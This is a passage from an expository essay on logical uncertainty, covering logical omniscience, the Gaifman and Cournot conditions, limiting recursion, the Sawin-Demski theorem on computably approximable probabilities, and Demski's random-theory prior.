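The argument is valid, so the bettor has to give up either the odds of one half or the rule that every implication constrains probabilities. Dogramaci's version of the rule allows the bettor to keep the odds. Under this version, O constrains the probability of winning only if the bettor can know that "O is true and I do not win" is false. The bettor cannot know this before computing the digit, and after computing it knows that O is false and gives it probability 0. The rule then requires only that winning have a probability of at least 0, which gives the bettor no reason to pay anything.

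The bettor can know that one of the two parities implies a win without knowing which, but this doesn't help, because only the false one implies it. To collect the money, the bettor would need a claim that was both false, so that it implied a win, and true, so that the win followed. In Garber's terms, "O implies that I win" can have probability 1/2, but its probability given O is 0, because a true claim about π does not imply that the bettor wins.

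This answer works only if the reasoner abandons O when it finds the contradiction. If Skipper and Bjerring's reasoner has a rule that infers everything from a contradiction, the objection applies again once n is large enough for the reasoner to complete the calculation. The worlds in which the digit is odd still have half the weight, and the rule can add "I win a billion dollars" to each of them. Avoiding this requires either leaving out that rule, which Bjerring and Skipper allow, or removing the weight from refuted worlds.

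### Whether rationality demands omniscience

A finite reasoner cannot be logically omniscient, but it may still fall short of an ideal as a result. Dogramaci reports that most Bayesians think it does, and discusses the philosophers David Christensen and Declan Smithies as defenders of this view. In Christensen's example, Kelly and Cherry both believe that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, but only Kelly believes that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Rationality therefore seems to require us to accept the consequences of our beliefs, but not to know every fact. Christensen argues that removing all mistakes like Kelly's would, in the limit, make us logically omniscient.

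Dogramaci thinks this generalises too quickly. In his view, Kelly is at fault because she has, or ought to have, an interest in whether she is in danger. Following Gilbert Harman, he holds that we need not draw conclusions that would only clutter our minds, such as "either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese". Smithies argues that the logical facts give everyone a justification for believing every logical truth, and that an ideal person believes whatever they have justification for. Dogramaci replies that a justification permits a belief without requiring it.

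Another defence compares omniscience with perfect chess. Even Garry Kasparov falls short of perfect play, but we understand what perfect play is. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make a move at every turn, but a believer can have no opinion. This reply works for most logical truths, but not for someone who must bet on the 10^100th digit of π. That person has to choose a digit and has an obvious interest in the answer. They are excused because they cannot do the calculation, not because knowing the answer would clutter their mind.

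The dispute therefore depends on whether limited computing power can excuse a reasoner from an ideal of rationality. Dogramaci distinguishes a reasoner with unlimited speed and memory from one who obeys every norm of rationality perfectly. He sees no reason to think the second must also have unlimited speed and memory, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality. He admits that he is relying on our understanding of the concept and has no further argument. Defenders of coherence also point out that anyone who violates the probability axioms has less accurate opinions than someone who obeys them. Dogramaci does not dispute the mathematics, but says that accuracy differs from rationality, since believing a theorem without proof may be accurate and still irrational.

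In *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief*, Dantas gives a practical reason not to imitate an unlimited reasoner. Someone who could draw inferences instantly, and had a way to check answers, could solve any problem by guessing at random and checking each guess. This would be a terrible method for a finite reasoner, so following an ideal that assumes unlimited resources can be the wrong way to use limited ones.

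Dogramaci's position seems better for choosing odds. On his view, a person who gives each digit 1/10 has made no mistake, while a person who gives both parities 0.6 has. By an omniscient standard, both are mistaken, but that standard is still useful for scoring the bets once somebody has computed the digit.

Skipper and Bjerring accept that omniscience may be interesting as an ideal, but they want a theory of people who cannot achieve it. Francesco Berto and Jago have objected that Skipper and Bjerring's model describes which inferences a person can make, not which ones they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that, for the reason Harman gave, no formal theory should require people to make every inference they can. But a reasoner limited to a thousand steps still has to choose which inferences to make, and the model gives no guidance on that choice.

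### Why no number of steps refutes H

Raising n eventually settles the 10^100th digit of π and exposes the contradiction in Parikh's theory, but it never refutes H. With a complete set of inference rules, Skipper and Bjerring's reasoner can reach all the logical consequences of its premises and nothing else as n grows without limit, and the falsity of H is not a logical consequence of PA. For the same reason, no proof in PA could support an assertion, in Artemov and Kuznets's style, that the agent knows H to be false after n steps, for any n.

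Parikh's theory becomes consistent if we replace the axiom that θ is not feasible with the axiom "some number is not feasible", because the new theory has a nonstandard model in which only the ordinary numbers are feasible. We can still prove that any given number is feasible by counting up to it from 0, but no finite proof covers all the numbers at once. H has the same structure. For each number n, PA proves that the program has not halted by step n, while H is the statement that the program halts at some unspecified step.

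Dogramaci's rules can still apply to H, because they refer to what a person can know and not only to what that person can prove from PA. Someone who is in a position to know that PA is consistent ought to give H probability 0.

A refutation of H in PA would show that H is true. It would be a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent. The program would then eventually find a proof of "0 = 1" and halt. PA therefore refutes H if and only if H is true. A reasoner that has searched for n steps without refuting H should not count this in H's favour. Like the program's failure to halt so far, the failed search is, if anything, evidence that H is false.

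## Learning a universal statement from its instances

Each failed search for a refutation of H corresponds to one more step at which the program has not halted. Whether these steps should make a reasoner more confident that the program never halts depends on how the reasoner's probabilities for the individual steps relate to its probability for the universal statement.

### The Gaifman condition

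Coherence settles half of this relation. "Every n has F" implies "0 to n all have F", so the universal statement cannot be more probable than any of these finite conjunctions. As n grows, the conjunctions never become more probable, so their probabilities approach a limit, and the probability of the universal statement is at most that limit. Coherence allows it to be lower. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced the requirement that the two be equal:

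P(every n has F) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n → ∞

Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named the condition after Gaifman in 1966. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, use an equivalent form for "some", in which the probability that some number has F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0 to n has F.

The condition is the probabilistic counterpart of the omega rule. If F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on each have probability 1, so does every finite conjunction of them, and the condition then gives "every n has F" probability 1. Unlike the omega rule, the condition also applies when the instances are uncertain.

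Let F(n) be the statement that a particular program has not halted by step n. The two sides of the equation then differ by the probability that the program halts, but not at step 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary step. In the nonstandard model M, the program does this by halting at step c. The Gaifman condition requires this probability to be 0.

### Watching a program whose code is hidden

Suppose a reasoner can watch a program run but cannot read its code. It gives probability 1/2 to "the program never halts" and 2^−(k+1) to "the program halts at step k", for each k ≥ 1. The halting probabilities add up to the remaining 1/2, so the Gaifman condition holds.

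After n steps without a halt, the reasoner can rule out halting at steps 1 to n. A probability of 2^−(n+1) remains on later steps, so

P(never halts | no halt by step n) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 2^−(n+1)) = 1/(1 + 2^−n)

The probability that the program never halts is 2/3 after it has run for one step, 0.97 after five and 0.999 after ten. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, because the program could always halt at the next step.

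Now move 0.1 from "never halts" to "halts, but at no ordinary step". The calculation becomes

P(halts | no halt by step n) = (0.1 + 2^−(n+1)) / (0.5 + 2^−(n+1))

The probability of halting starts at 0.6, falls to 0.201 after ten steps, and then stays just above 0.2 however long the program runs. Each observation rules out halting at one ordinary step, so no number of observations can remove the 0.1. The reasoner eventually becomes almost certain that the program will not halt within the next million steps, but still assigns a probability of 0.2 to its halting.

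The two reasoners give the same probability to halting at step k, for every k. They therefore agree about everything they could observe, so no record of the run could show which started with the better probabilities.

A reasoner can satisfy the Gaifman condition and still fail to learn a universal statement from its instances. Suppose a reasoner gives the program probability 1/2 of halting at the next step, however long it has already run. Halting at step k then has probability 2^−k. These probabilities sum to 1, which leaves 0 for "never halts". After a million steps without a halt, the reasoner is still certain that the program will eventually halt, and still gives probability 1/2 to its halting at the next step. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) describes the same failure with ravens. Someone who treats the colours of ravens as independent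 coin tosses remains certain that some raven is not black, however many black ones they see.

Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give a consistent sentence probability 0, because no evidence can then raise that probability. They also prove that, under general conditions, two observers who give 0 to the same sentences will almost surely come to agree as evidence accumulates. For instance, a second observer might start with 0.1 on "never halts" and divide the other 0.9 among the steps in the same proportions as before. After ten steps without a halt, this observer gives 0.991 to "never halts", close to the first observer's 0.999.

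How fast a reasoner learns depends on how it spreads the probability of halting across steps. If halting at step k has probability 1/(2k(k + 1)), the total is again 1/2, but more of it lies on late steps. The probability of "never halts" after n steps without halting is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is only 0.917 after ten steps and takes 998 steps to reach 0.999.

Suppose the hidden program could be any program, and each program has a positive, computable weight. Then no computable function gives the number of steps needed to reach a given level of confidence that the hidden program will never halt. Such a function would solve the halting problem. For a program of weight w, one could use it to calculate a number of steps after which the programs that halt later have a total weight of less than w. If the program was still running after that many steps, its weight would be too large for it to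 be one of those, so it would never halt.

### Which universal statements a reasoner can learn

Hutter and colleagues determine exactly which probabilities allow this kind of learning. They use higher-order logic, in which "every" can range over properties and functions as well as individuals. To learn a universal statement, a reasoner must give it a positive probability at the start, but giving every consistent sentence a positive probability would violate the Gaifman condition.

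The sentence "Q and H", where Q is Robinson arithmetic, shows why. It is consistent, so a reasoner avoiding all dogmatism would give it a positive probability. But by the Gaifman condition, the probability of "Q and H" is the limit of the probabilities of "Q holds, and some number up to n codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" as n grows. Q refutes each of these, so the limit is 0.

Hutter and colleagues therefore ask for an open mind only about separating models. In a separating model, any two different functions that the language can name differ for some argument that it can also name. A property is a function whose values are "true" and "false", so if "every n has F" is false in a separating model, some n with a name lacks F there. M is not separating, because the only numbers in it that code a proof of "0 = 1" are extra numbers, which have no names. A model with extra numbers can still be separating,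 as long as no property that the language can express fails only for extra numbers.

A probability satisfies the Cournot condition if it gives a positive value to every sentence that is true in some separating model. The name comes from Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. A probability confirms a universal hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis, given its first n instances, tends to 1 as n grows. Hutter and colleagues proved that, for languages with countably many symbols, a probability confirms every universal hypothesis that has a separating model exactly when it satisfies both the Gaifman and the Cournot conditions.

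Most of the proof comes from one equation. A universal statement implies its instances, so

P(every n has F | F(0) and … and F(n)) = P(every n has F) / P(F(0) and … and F(n))

The ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator tends to the numerator. In the example with 0.1 on extra steps, the numerator is 0.4 and the denominator tends to 0.5, so the ratio tends to 0.8. For the reasoner who expects each step to be like a coin toss, the numerator is 0.

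We still have to show that any probability confirming all these hypotheses must satisfy both conditions. Any sentence A is equivalent to the universal statement "for every x, A holds and x = x". If A is true in a separating model, the probability must confirm this statement, so it must give A a positive value, as the Cournot condition requires.

The equation also gives the Gaifman condition for every universal hypothesis that has a separating model. If "every n has F" has no separating model, then in some separating model a number with a name, t, lacks F. The statement "for every n, either n has F or t lacks F" is true in that model, so the Gaifman condition holds for that statement. Subtracting the probability that t lacks F from both sides of its Gaifman condition gives the condition for "every n has F".

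Hutter and colleagues construct a probability that satisfies both conditions as follows:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. Choose one separating model for each sentence on the list.
3. Give the model for the ith sentence weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, half the terms of Leibniz's series, and add up to 1.
4. Let the probability of any sentence be the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

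The ith sentence on the list has a probability of at least 1/(i(i + 1)), so the Cournot condition holds. The Gaifman condition holds because all the weight is on separating models. But nobody could use this construction to set odds, because no procedure decides which sentences have separating models. The weights also depend on the arbitrary order of the list. The theorem guarantees the right opinion in the limit, and Hutter and colleagues qualify their recommendation of these probabilities as a starting point with "at least asymptotically".

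They find no simple rule that assigns probabilities only to the instances and still lets a reasoner confirm every universal hypothesis. So someone who only cares whether the hidden program will halt at the next step still has to consider the probability that it never halts.

The theorem also depends on which names the language contains. Many formal languages have an operator for "the one thing that has F", which could form the name "the first step at which the program halts". In M, this would name c. c would then be an instance under the Gaifman condition, although no observer could ever reach it, and observing steps 1, 2, 3 and so on would no longer be enough to confirm that the program never halts. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out of their logic because they know of no other way to avoid the problem and other expressions can replace it.

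### Certainty about pure arithmetic

The code of H's program is known, so a coherent reasoner that accepts PA is certain before the run that the program will not have halted by any given step. Watching the run therefore does not change the probability it gives H. If that probability is 0.3 at the start, it will still be 0.3 after any number of steps. A coherent reasoner that accepts PA and also satisfies the Gaifman condition must give H probability 0 from the start.

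If a coherent probability satisfies the Gaifman condition and assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA, then it assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. The proof is the same induction on the number of quantifiers as for the omega rule, with "has probability 1" in place of "has a derivation". Only the case of "every" needs the Gaifman condition. If "every n has F" is true, then F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are true and have one quantifier fewer. Each therefore has probability 1 by the induction hypothesis, and so does "every n has F" by the Gaifman condition.

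A false sentence has probability 0 because its negation is true. The condition therefore leaves nothing in pure arithmetic uncertain. "There are infinitely many twin primes" and each claim about the 10^100th digit of π must have probability 0 or 1. Coherence alone still allows a choice of weights for the different models of PA, by a theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman. The Gaifman condition limits the choice to models in which exactly the true sentences of arithmetic hold, so every remaining choice of weights gives the same probabilities. This goes further than logical omniscience, because a reasoner that meets the condition also knows the truths that PA does not prove. No computer can even approximate these probabilities in the limit.

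This does not conflict with the example of the hidden program, because the steps in that example are data, not theorems. Gaifman and Snir separate data from theorems by adding empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as a predicate for "toss n lands heads". All their possible worlds have the ordinary numbers and the same arithmetic truths, but the results of the tosses vary, so "every toss lands heads" can have any probability.

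To put the hidden program into this framework, let e be an unknown number that codes it. Arithmetic determines, for each possible value of e, whether the program halts and at which step. A reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition already knows all these answers and is uncertain only about e. The probability of 1/2 that it gives to "never halts" is the total weight it places on programs that never halt. By watching the run, it learns more about which program is running but nothing new about arithmetic. If someone showed it the code, it would know immediately whether the program halts.

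A finite reasoner that has a program's code but has not yet analysed it is much like someone watching a program whose code is hidden, and it might reasonably treat each step as new evidence. But it would be giving some theorems a probability below 1, which is incoherent, so Hutter and colleagues' theorem would not apply to it.

### The dispute over countable additivity

The question of whether a rational person must satisfy the Gaifman condition is closely connected to an older dispute over whether probabilities must be countably additive. Both sides accept that the probability that one of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite sequence of exclusive events. Like the Gaifman condition, it requires the probability that the hidden program halts to equal the sum of the probabilities that it halts at step 1, step 2,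 step 3 and so on.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number. Some ticket is certain to win, so countable additivity requires the tickets' probabilities to sum to 1. But the sum is infinite if each ticket has the same positive probability, and 0 if each has probability 0. De Finetti thought that a theory of belief should allow someone to regard all the numbers as equally likely, since we can easily imagine doing so. If probabilities only have to be finitely additive, each ticket can have probability 0.

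Suppose the 0.1 in the earlier example is instead the reasoner's probability that a fair lottery over all the ordinary steps determines when the program halts. The lottery adds nothing to the probability of halting at any particular step, so the calculation is unchanged and the probability of halting again settles at 0.2. This reasoner does not believe in nonstandard numbers, but it still cannot learn that the program never halts, which is a serious drawback of treating all the steps alike.

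Countable additivity does not by itself imply the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues prove that, over the set of all models, every finitely additive probability on sentences is already countably additive. This follows from the compactness theorem, by which a collection of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. A reasoner who gives M weight 0.1 therefore violates the Gaifman condition but not countable additivity, because M is one of the models in which the program has not halted by any ordinary step. The Gaifman condition also requires the non-separating models to have a total weight of 0, so someone who accepts countable additivity must still decide whether to give models like M any weight.

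The usual defence of countable additivity is that it makes theorems about learning possible. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild reports that Andrei Kolmogorov introduced it for mathematical convenience, and that many results about long-run convergence to the truth depend on it. Critics object that experience is always finite, so these results have no practical relevance. Hutter and colleagues reply that results about the limit are usually easier to obtain, and help in finding good probabilities for the finite case. The example partly supports Hutter and colleagues, since after ten steps one reasoner gives "never halts" a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.8. But even then the two reasoners agree about every possible observation, so the critics could say that the difference has no practical effect.

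Lopez-Wild bases a different argument on what a bounded agent can do. He assumes that the agent can do whatever a computer could do with unlimited time and memory, a standard between unlimited computing power and each agent's actual abilities. He proves that no computable probability on a countably generated algebra of events is finitely but not countably additive. He concludes that a bounded agent's probabilities must be countably additive if they are coherent, and that mere finite additivity cannot be a standard for such agents, because "ought" implies "can".

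De Finetti's lottery illustrates the proof. A machine must calculate the probability that the winning ticket belongs to a certain set, and receives the set as an endless stream of facts about its members. After reading finitely many facts, it must give an answer that differs from the correct one by less than 1/2. Suppose it answers after reading only that tickets 1 to m belong to the set. The correct answer is 1 if the set contains every ticket and 0 if it contains only those m tickets. No number is less than 1/2 away from both, so the machine will be wrong about one of these sets.

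This proof depends on presenting each event as an endless stream, but a sentence is a finite text that a reasoner can read in full before answering. If we describe sets of tickets only by a finite list of members or a finite list of exceptions, a simple program can compute the lottery's probabilities by returning 0 for a list of members and 1 for a list of exceptions. These probabilities are not countably additive, because each ticket has probability 0 and all of them together have probability 1. A program can also compute the probabilities that the reasoner with 0.1 on the lottery assigns to "halts at step k" and "never halts". Lopez-Wild's theorem therefore does not show that someone who bets on sentences must satisfy the Gaifman condition.

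The case for accepting the condition is much stronger for observations of a hidden program than for theorems of arithmetic. In pure arithmetic, satisfying the condition would require a reasoner to know every arithmetical truth, which no computer can do, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" is an argument against it. Violating the condition is computationally easier, as with the version of Hintikka's surface probabilities that settles on a positive value for H. For observations of a hidden program, the condition is easy to satisfy, since anyone can calculate with the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

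## Why no computable reasoner gets every case right in the limit

No computer can approximate probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition in pure arithmetic, because those probabilities must be 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. But a simple method eventually gets every sentence with one quantifier right, including H, though it may be wrong at first.

### Being right about H without knowing it

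Suppose a reasoner does nothing with a program's code except run it. After n steps without a halt, it gives "this program halts" a probability of 1/(n + 2). If the program halts, the reasoner raises the probability to 1 and leaves it there. For H's program, which never halts, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which approach the correct value of 0. Every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a number with the required property halts, so the reasoner is right in the limit about every Σ1 sentence. It is also right in the limit about every Π1 sentence if it gives each one a probability of 1 minus the probability of its negation.

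The reasoner's probabilities can be very inaccurate before they converge. If a program halts at step 10^100, the reasoner's probability that it halts falls to about 1 in 10^100 just before jumping to 1.

Two papers from 1965 studied methods of this kind. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, counts a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm keeps guessing forever and, after some finite point, always gives the same correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, lets a machine change its answer any finite number of times. If we always trust the latest answer, we will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, but Putnam notes that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

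A machine can reach the right answer about whether a program halts by changing its answer at most once, from "no" to "yes". It needs at most two changes for whether program a halts and program b does not. Putnam proved that a machine can keep within some fixed number of changes exactly when the question combines Σ1 questions using "and", "or" and "not".

If there is no fixed limit on how many times the machine may change its guess, it can solve exactly those problems for which both "yes" and "no" can be stated as Σ2 claims. A Σ2 claim is true if some number passes every test in an infinite series. The machine lists the candidates for both answers in turn (0 for "yes", 0 for "no", 1 for "yes" and so on) and guesses the answer supported by the first candidate that has not yet failed. The first candidate that never fails supports the right answer, and every candidate before it eventually fails,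 so the guesses settle on that answer. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (2025) credits the modern version of this result, the Limit Lemma, to Shoenfield.

In *Uncomputability*, Kelly (2003) recommends treating unsolvable formal problems as we treat empirical ones, where inquiry can converge to the truth without any signal that it has done so. A reasoner that watches H's program in this way learns that H is false much as it would learn that all ravens are black.

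The method fails for "there are infinitely many twin primes", which is Π2. A machine can test candidates only for the opposite answer, each of the form "no pair lies above N". It could guess "finitely many" while its current candidate survives and "infinitely many" whenever a new pair refutes it, but if there are infinitely many pairs, its guesses will alternate forever. This difficulty arises only for a method that has to handle every sentence, because a machine that always gives the same answer might happen to be right about any single one.

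### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that a computable reasoner cannot both get the Π1 sentences right and give every true Π2 sentence a positive probability. The second requirement is weaker than being right about every Π2 sentence, since it only means never completely ruling out a true one. Sawin and Demski proved the result at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their report in 2014.

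Let P(A) be the reasoner's limiting probability for the sentence A. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- P is coherent and gives the axioms of PA probability 1.
- P is computably approximable, so a program can produce values P₁(A), P₂(A), P₃(A) and so on that converge to P(A), though we may not know how fast.
- P(A) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence A.

It follows that P gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence. The proof has five steps.

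1. Every true Σ2 sentence has probability 1. If "some n is such that every m has R to it" is true, then some particular number a is such an n. "Every m has R to a" is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies the Σ2 sentence, which must be at least as probable.
2. Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0, because its negation is a true Σ2 sentence.
3. Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a positive probability. A Π2 sentence A would then be true exactly when P(A) > 0.
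4. The condition "P(A) > 0" has Σ2 form, because it amounts to "some n is such that Pₜ(A) is at least 1/n at every stage t after n". If the limit is positive, any large enough n will do. If the limit is 0, the values eventually fall below 1/n, whatever n is.
5. No Σ2 condition picks out exactly the true Π2 sentences. For any such condition, Gödel's method of constructing G also gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "D does not meet the condition". The negation of a Σ2 condition is Π2, so D is equivalent to a Π2 sentence. If the condition picked out the true ones, D would be true exactly when it was not true.

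With "P(A) > 0" as the condition, D is true exactly when P(D) = 0. D cannot be false, because step 2 would then give it probability 0, which would make it true. So D is a true Π2 sentence with probability 0.

D is equivalent to the claim that a certain program halts on every input. Given a number n, the program checks the values of Pₜ(D) after stage n and halts when it finds one below 1/n. For each particular input, PA can prove that the program halts by reproducing its run. The reasoner therefore violates the Gaifman condition to the greatest possible degree, because it is certain that the program halts on each particular input but also certain that it fails to halt on some input.

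Sawin and Demski's abstract, in MIRI's *New report*, describes the result a little differently. They assume that a reasoner becomes ever more confident of a true Π1 statement as it sees more examples, and conclude that this, with some plausible coherence properties, leads to "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities assigned to some short true Π2 statements". The two versions are compatible, since a probability of 0 is lower than any positive bound. The word "short" matters because a low probability for a long sentence would be unremarkable. Someone who is unsure about n independent claims has to spread their confidence over 2ⁿ combinations, each of which takes a long sentence to describe. D is not long in this way, because everything in it except the program that approximates P has a fixed length.

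### Why the three assumptions cannot all hold

The three assumptions contradict each other, although the theorem seems to allow a coherent reasoner to be certain of every Π1 truth if it accepts being wrong about some Π2 sentences. We can show the contradiction by adapting a simpler argument about computable probabilities.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes a coherent P as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking for ever, and notes that no computable P is coherent. To see why, suppose a program could calculate any value of a coherent P to within 0.1. Let it answer "yes" to a sentence if the calculated value is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Gödel's method gives a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to R". If the program answers "no", PA can reproduce the calculation and so prove R. Then P(R) = 1, so the program would have answered "yes".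 If it answers "yes", PA refutes R, so P(R) = 0 and the program would have answered "no".

If P is only computably approximable, we can replace the program's answers with guesses in the style of Gold and Putnam. The guess about A starts as "no". It becomes "yes" whenever an approximation to P(A) is above 2/3, becomes "no" whenever one is below 1/3, and otherwise stays the same. Since the approximations converge, the guess changes only finitely often. Let R be equivalent to "the guess about R settles on 'no'". This is a Σ2 sentence, because it states that after some stage every guess is "no".

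- If the guess settles on "no", R is a true Σ2 sentence, so P(R) = 1. The approximations must eventually stay above 2/3, which changes the guess to "yes".
- If the guess settles on "yes", then "the guess about R settles on 'yes'" is a true Σ2 sentence and has probability 1. PA proves that a guess cannot settle on both answers, so this sentence implies that R is false. Then P(R) = 0, which changes the guess to "no".

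Both cases are impossible, so no P satisfies all three assumptions. Sawin and Demski's conclusion can therefore apply to an actual reasoner only if that reasoner is less than fully coherent. Their proof needs only two rules of coherence: "some n has F" must be at least as probable as each of its instances, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. A reasoner could follow both rules by being right about sentences with one quantifier and assigning probability 1 to every sentence written in Σ2 form and 0 to every sentence written in Π2 form. But it would then assign 0 to "every number is either twice some number or one more than twice some number", which PA proves.

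The argument about R still works if every true Π1 sentence must have a probability of at least 0.7 rather than 1, because R would then have a probability of at least 0.7 in the first case and at most 0.3 in the second.

A coherent, computably approximable P must even give some true Π1 sentences probabilities as close to 0 as we like. Suppose instead that the probabilities of all true Π1 sentences had a positive lower bound, and let c be the greatest one. Choose a true Π1 sentence B with a probability below c/0.7, and condition on B. For any true Π1 sentence A, "A and B" is also true and equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so its probability is at least c, and the probability of A given B is more than 0.7. But these conditional probabilities are also coherent and computably approximable, and we have just seen that no such probabilities can exceed 0.7 for every true Π1 sentence.

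No computer can approximate the probabilities of a reasoner that divides its confidence between the ordinary numbers and the nonstandard model M. If the ordinary numbers had weight 0.7, every true sentence would have a probability of at least 0.7. No computer can approximate the probabilities for any other positive weight either, so a coherent reasoner whose opinions a computer can approximate must give the ordinary numbers a weight of 0.

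### Whether Gaifman and Snir already had the result

After the workshop, people asked online whether Sawin's theorem was a special case of one that Gaifman and Snir published in 1982. Gaifman and Snir had proved that a certain consistent Π2 sentence has probability 0 under every probability definable in arithmetic.

The sentence describes data, here a series of coin tosses. It is true if toss n lands heads exactly when n codes a true sentence of arithmetic. One possible series fits this description, so the sentence is consistent. If a definable probability gave it a positive value, we could define arithmetical truth, because a sentence of arithmetic would be true exactly when its toss was certain to land heads, given that the tosses fit the description. Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition.

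Participants in the discussion tentatively concluded that Sawin's theorem was probably not a special case of Gaifman and Snir's. One pointed out that every truth of pure arithmetic has probability 1 in Gaifman and Snir's framework, so no computer could approximate their probabilities. This seems right. Their theorem cannot apply to D, because D is a true sentence of pure arithmetic and so has probability 1. Their coin-toss sentence is also the same for every definable probability, whereas D depends on P.

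But they did have the main ingredient of the proof. In a remark on how complex their probabilities must be, they use the fact that a condition that is too simple cannot pick out the truths at a given level of complexity. They also found a similar trade-off for data, where a probability must be more complex to give positive values to a wider class of consistent sentences.

### Which assumption to give up

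We can keep any two of the three assumptions, and the choice makes a large difference to H.

If we give up coherence, we can use the reasoner that simply runs programs. Its probability for H approaches 0, as it should. In the limit it is right about every sentence with one quantifier, and therefore coherent about them, so its incoherence matters little to someone who bets only on whether particular programs halt. But it can be incoherent about sentences with more quantifiers. Suppose it tests "no even number above 2 is prime" until it is 99 per cent sure, but leaves all Σ2 sentences at 50 per cent. A bookmaker can sell it a $1 ticket on that sentence for 99 cents and buy from it a $1 ticket on "some number is larger than every even prime" for 50 cents. The first sentence implies the second, so the bookmaker's ticket pays whenever the reasoner's does, and the bookmaker keeps at least 49 cents.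 The reasoner could correct this mistake by following a short proof, but by the argument about R, no computable way of correcting such mistakes will remove them all, even in the limit.

A reasoner that gives up computable approximability can adopt the probabilities that Hutter and colleagues recommend, which satisfy the Gaifman condition. H then has probability 0, but no computer can help the reasoner find these values.

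We can give up less if we allow one limit inside another. For each number N, a machine can settle in the limit whether any twin primes lie above N. The final answers for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on are either always "yes" or change once to "no", so a second limit, taken over N, would tell us whether there are infinitely many pairs. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that repeating the limit operation finitely often yields every function definable in arithmetic. Two limits are enough for a coherent reasoner to be certain of every Π1 truth, but no finite number is enough for Hutter and colleagues' probabilities, because they are not definable in arithmetic. Two limits are also of no practical use to someone who has to bet, because nobody can wait for the first to finish before starting the second.

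A reasoner that gives up certainty about Π1 truths can remain coherent in the limit, and a computer can approximate its opinions. Mercier and colleagues construct a simple example by going through all sentences in some order. They accept each sentence unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already accepted, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences have probability 1 and all others 0. A computer can approximate this by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices when it finds a contradiction.

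PA cannot refute H, so if H comes first in the order, the reasoner accepts it and becomes certain of a falsehood. If "not H" comes first, the reasoner becomes certain of the truth, but only by luck. Mercier and colleagues also mix several of these assignments to get intermediate probabilities. Mixing these two equally would give H a probability of 1/2, which avoids certainty but still does not depend on whether PA is consistent.

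Demski's prior, which builds up a theory from randomly drawn sentences, takes the same option in a less arbitrary way. So do logical inductors, which are computable methods of pricing sentences against which no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes Demski's prior as coherent and computably approximable, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probabilities of logical inductors are coherent. With PA as their axioms, both give H a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Adding "PA is consistent" to the axioms would settle H, but the results above also apply to the enlarged theory, so other true Π1 sentences would still have arbitrarily low probabilities.

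Mercier and colleagues are dissatisfied with their own construction because we cannot tell at any finite stage how close an approximation is to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They reject the comparison with statistical methods that are reliable only for large samples, since statisticians usually know how fast those methods converge. For a finite reasoner, they write, coming close is no better than failing by a wide margin.

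This is a serious objection to relying on a limit alone, but it doesn't favor the reasoner that merely runs programs, because no method that is right about every program, including that one, has a computable rate of convergence. If a reasoner has to bet before the limit, a method's value depends on how good its probabilities are at finite stages.

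## Priors over sentences and updating on proofs

Mercier and colleagues' reasoner goes through the sentences in a fixed order, so whether it accepts H depends on whether H or "not H" comes first. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski draws the sentences at random, so he doesn't have to choose an order.

### Building a theory at random

Demski's procedure builds up a random theory. If it starts from the axioms of PA, it works as follows:

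1. Draw a sentence at random. A grammar produces it symbol by symbol, so short sentences are more likely than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with PA and with all the sentences kept so far. Otherwise, discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it. Let μ(A) be the chance of drawing A on a single draw. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) makes μ(A) proportional to 2^(−length of A), so each extra symbol halves μ(A).

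These probabilities are coherent. A theorem of PA never contradicts anything the procedure has kept, so the procedure keeps it when it is eventually drawn, and the theorem has probability 1. If the procedure has kept A, and A implies B, then it can never keep "not B" and will eventually draw and keep B, so B is at least as probable as A. For every sentence, the procedure eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation, but never both.

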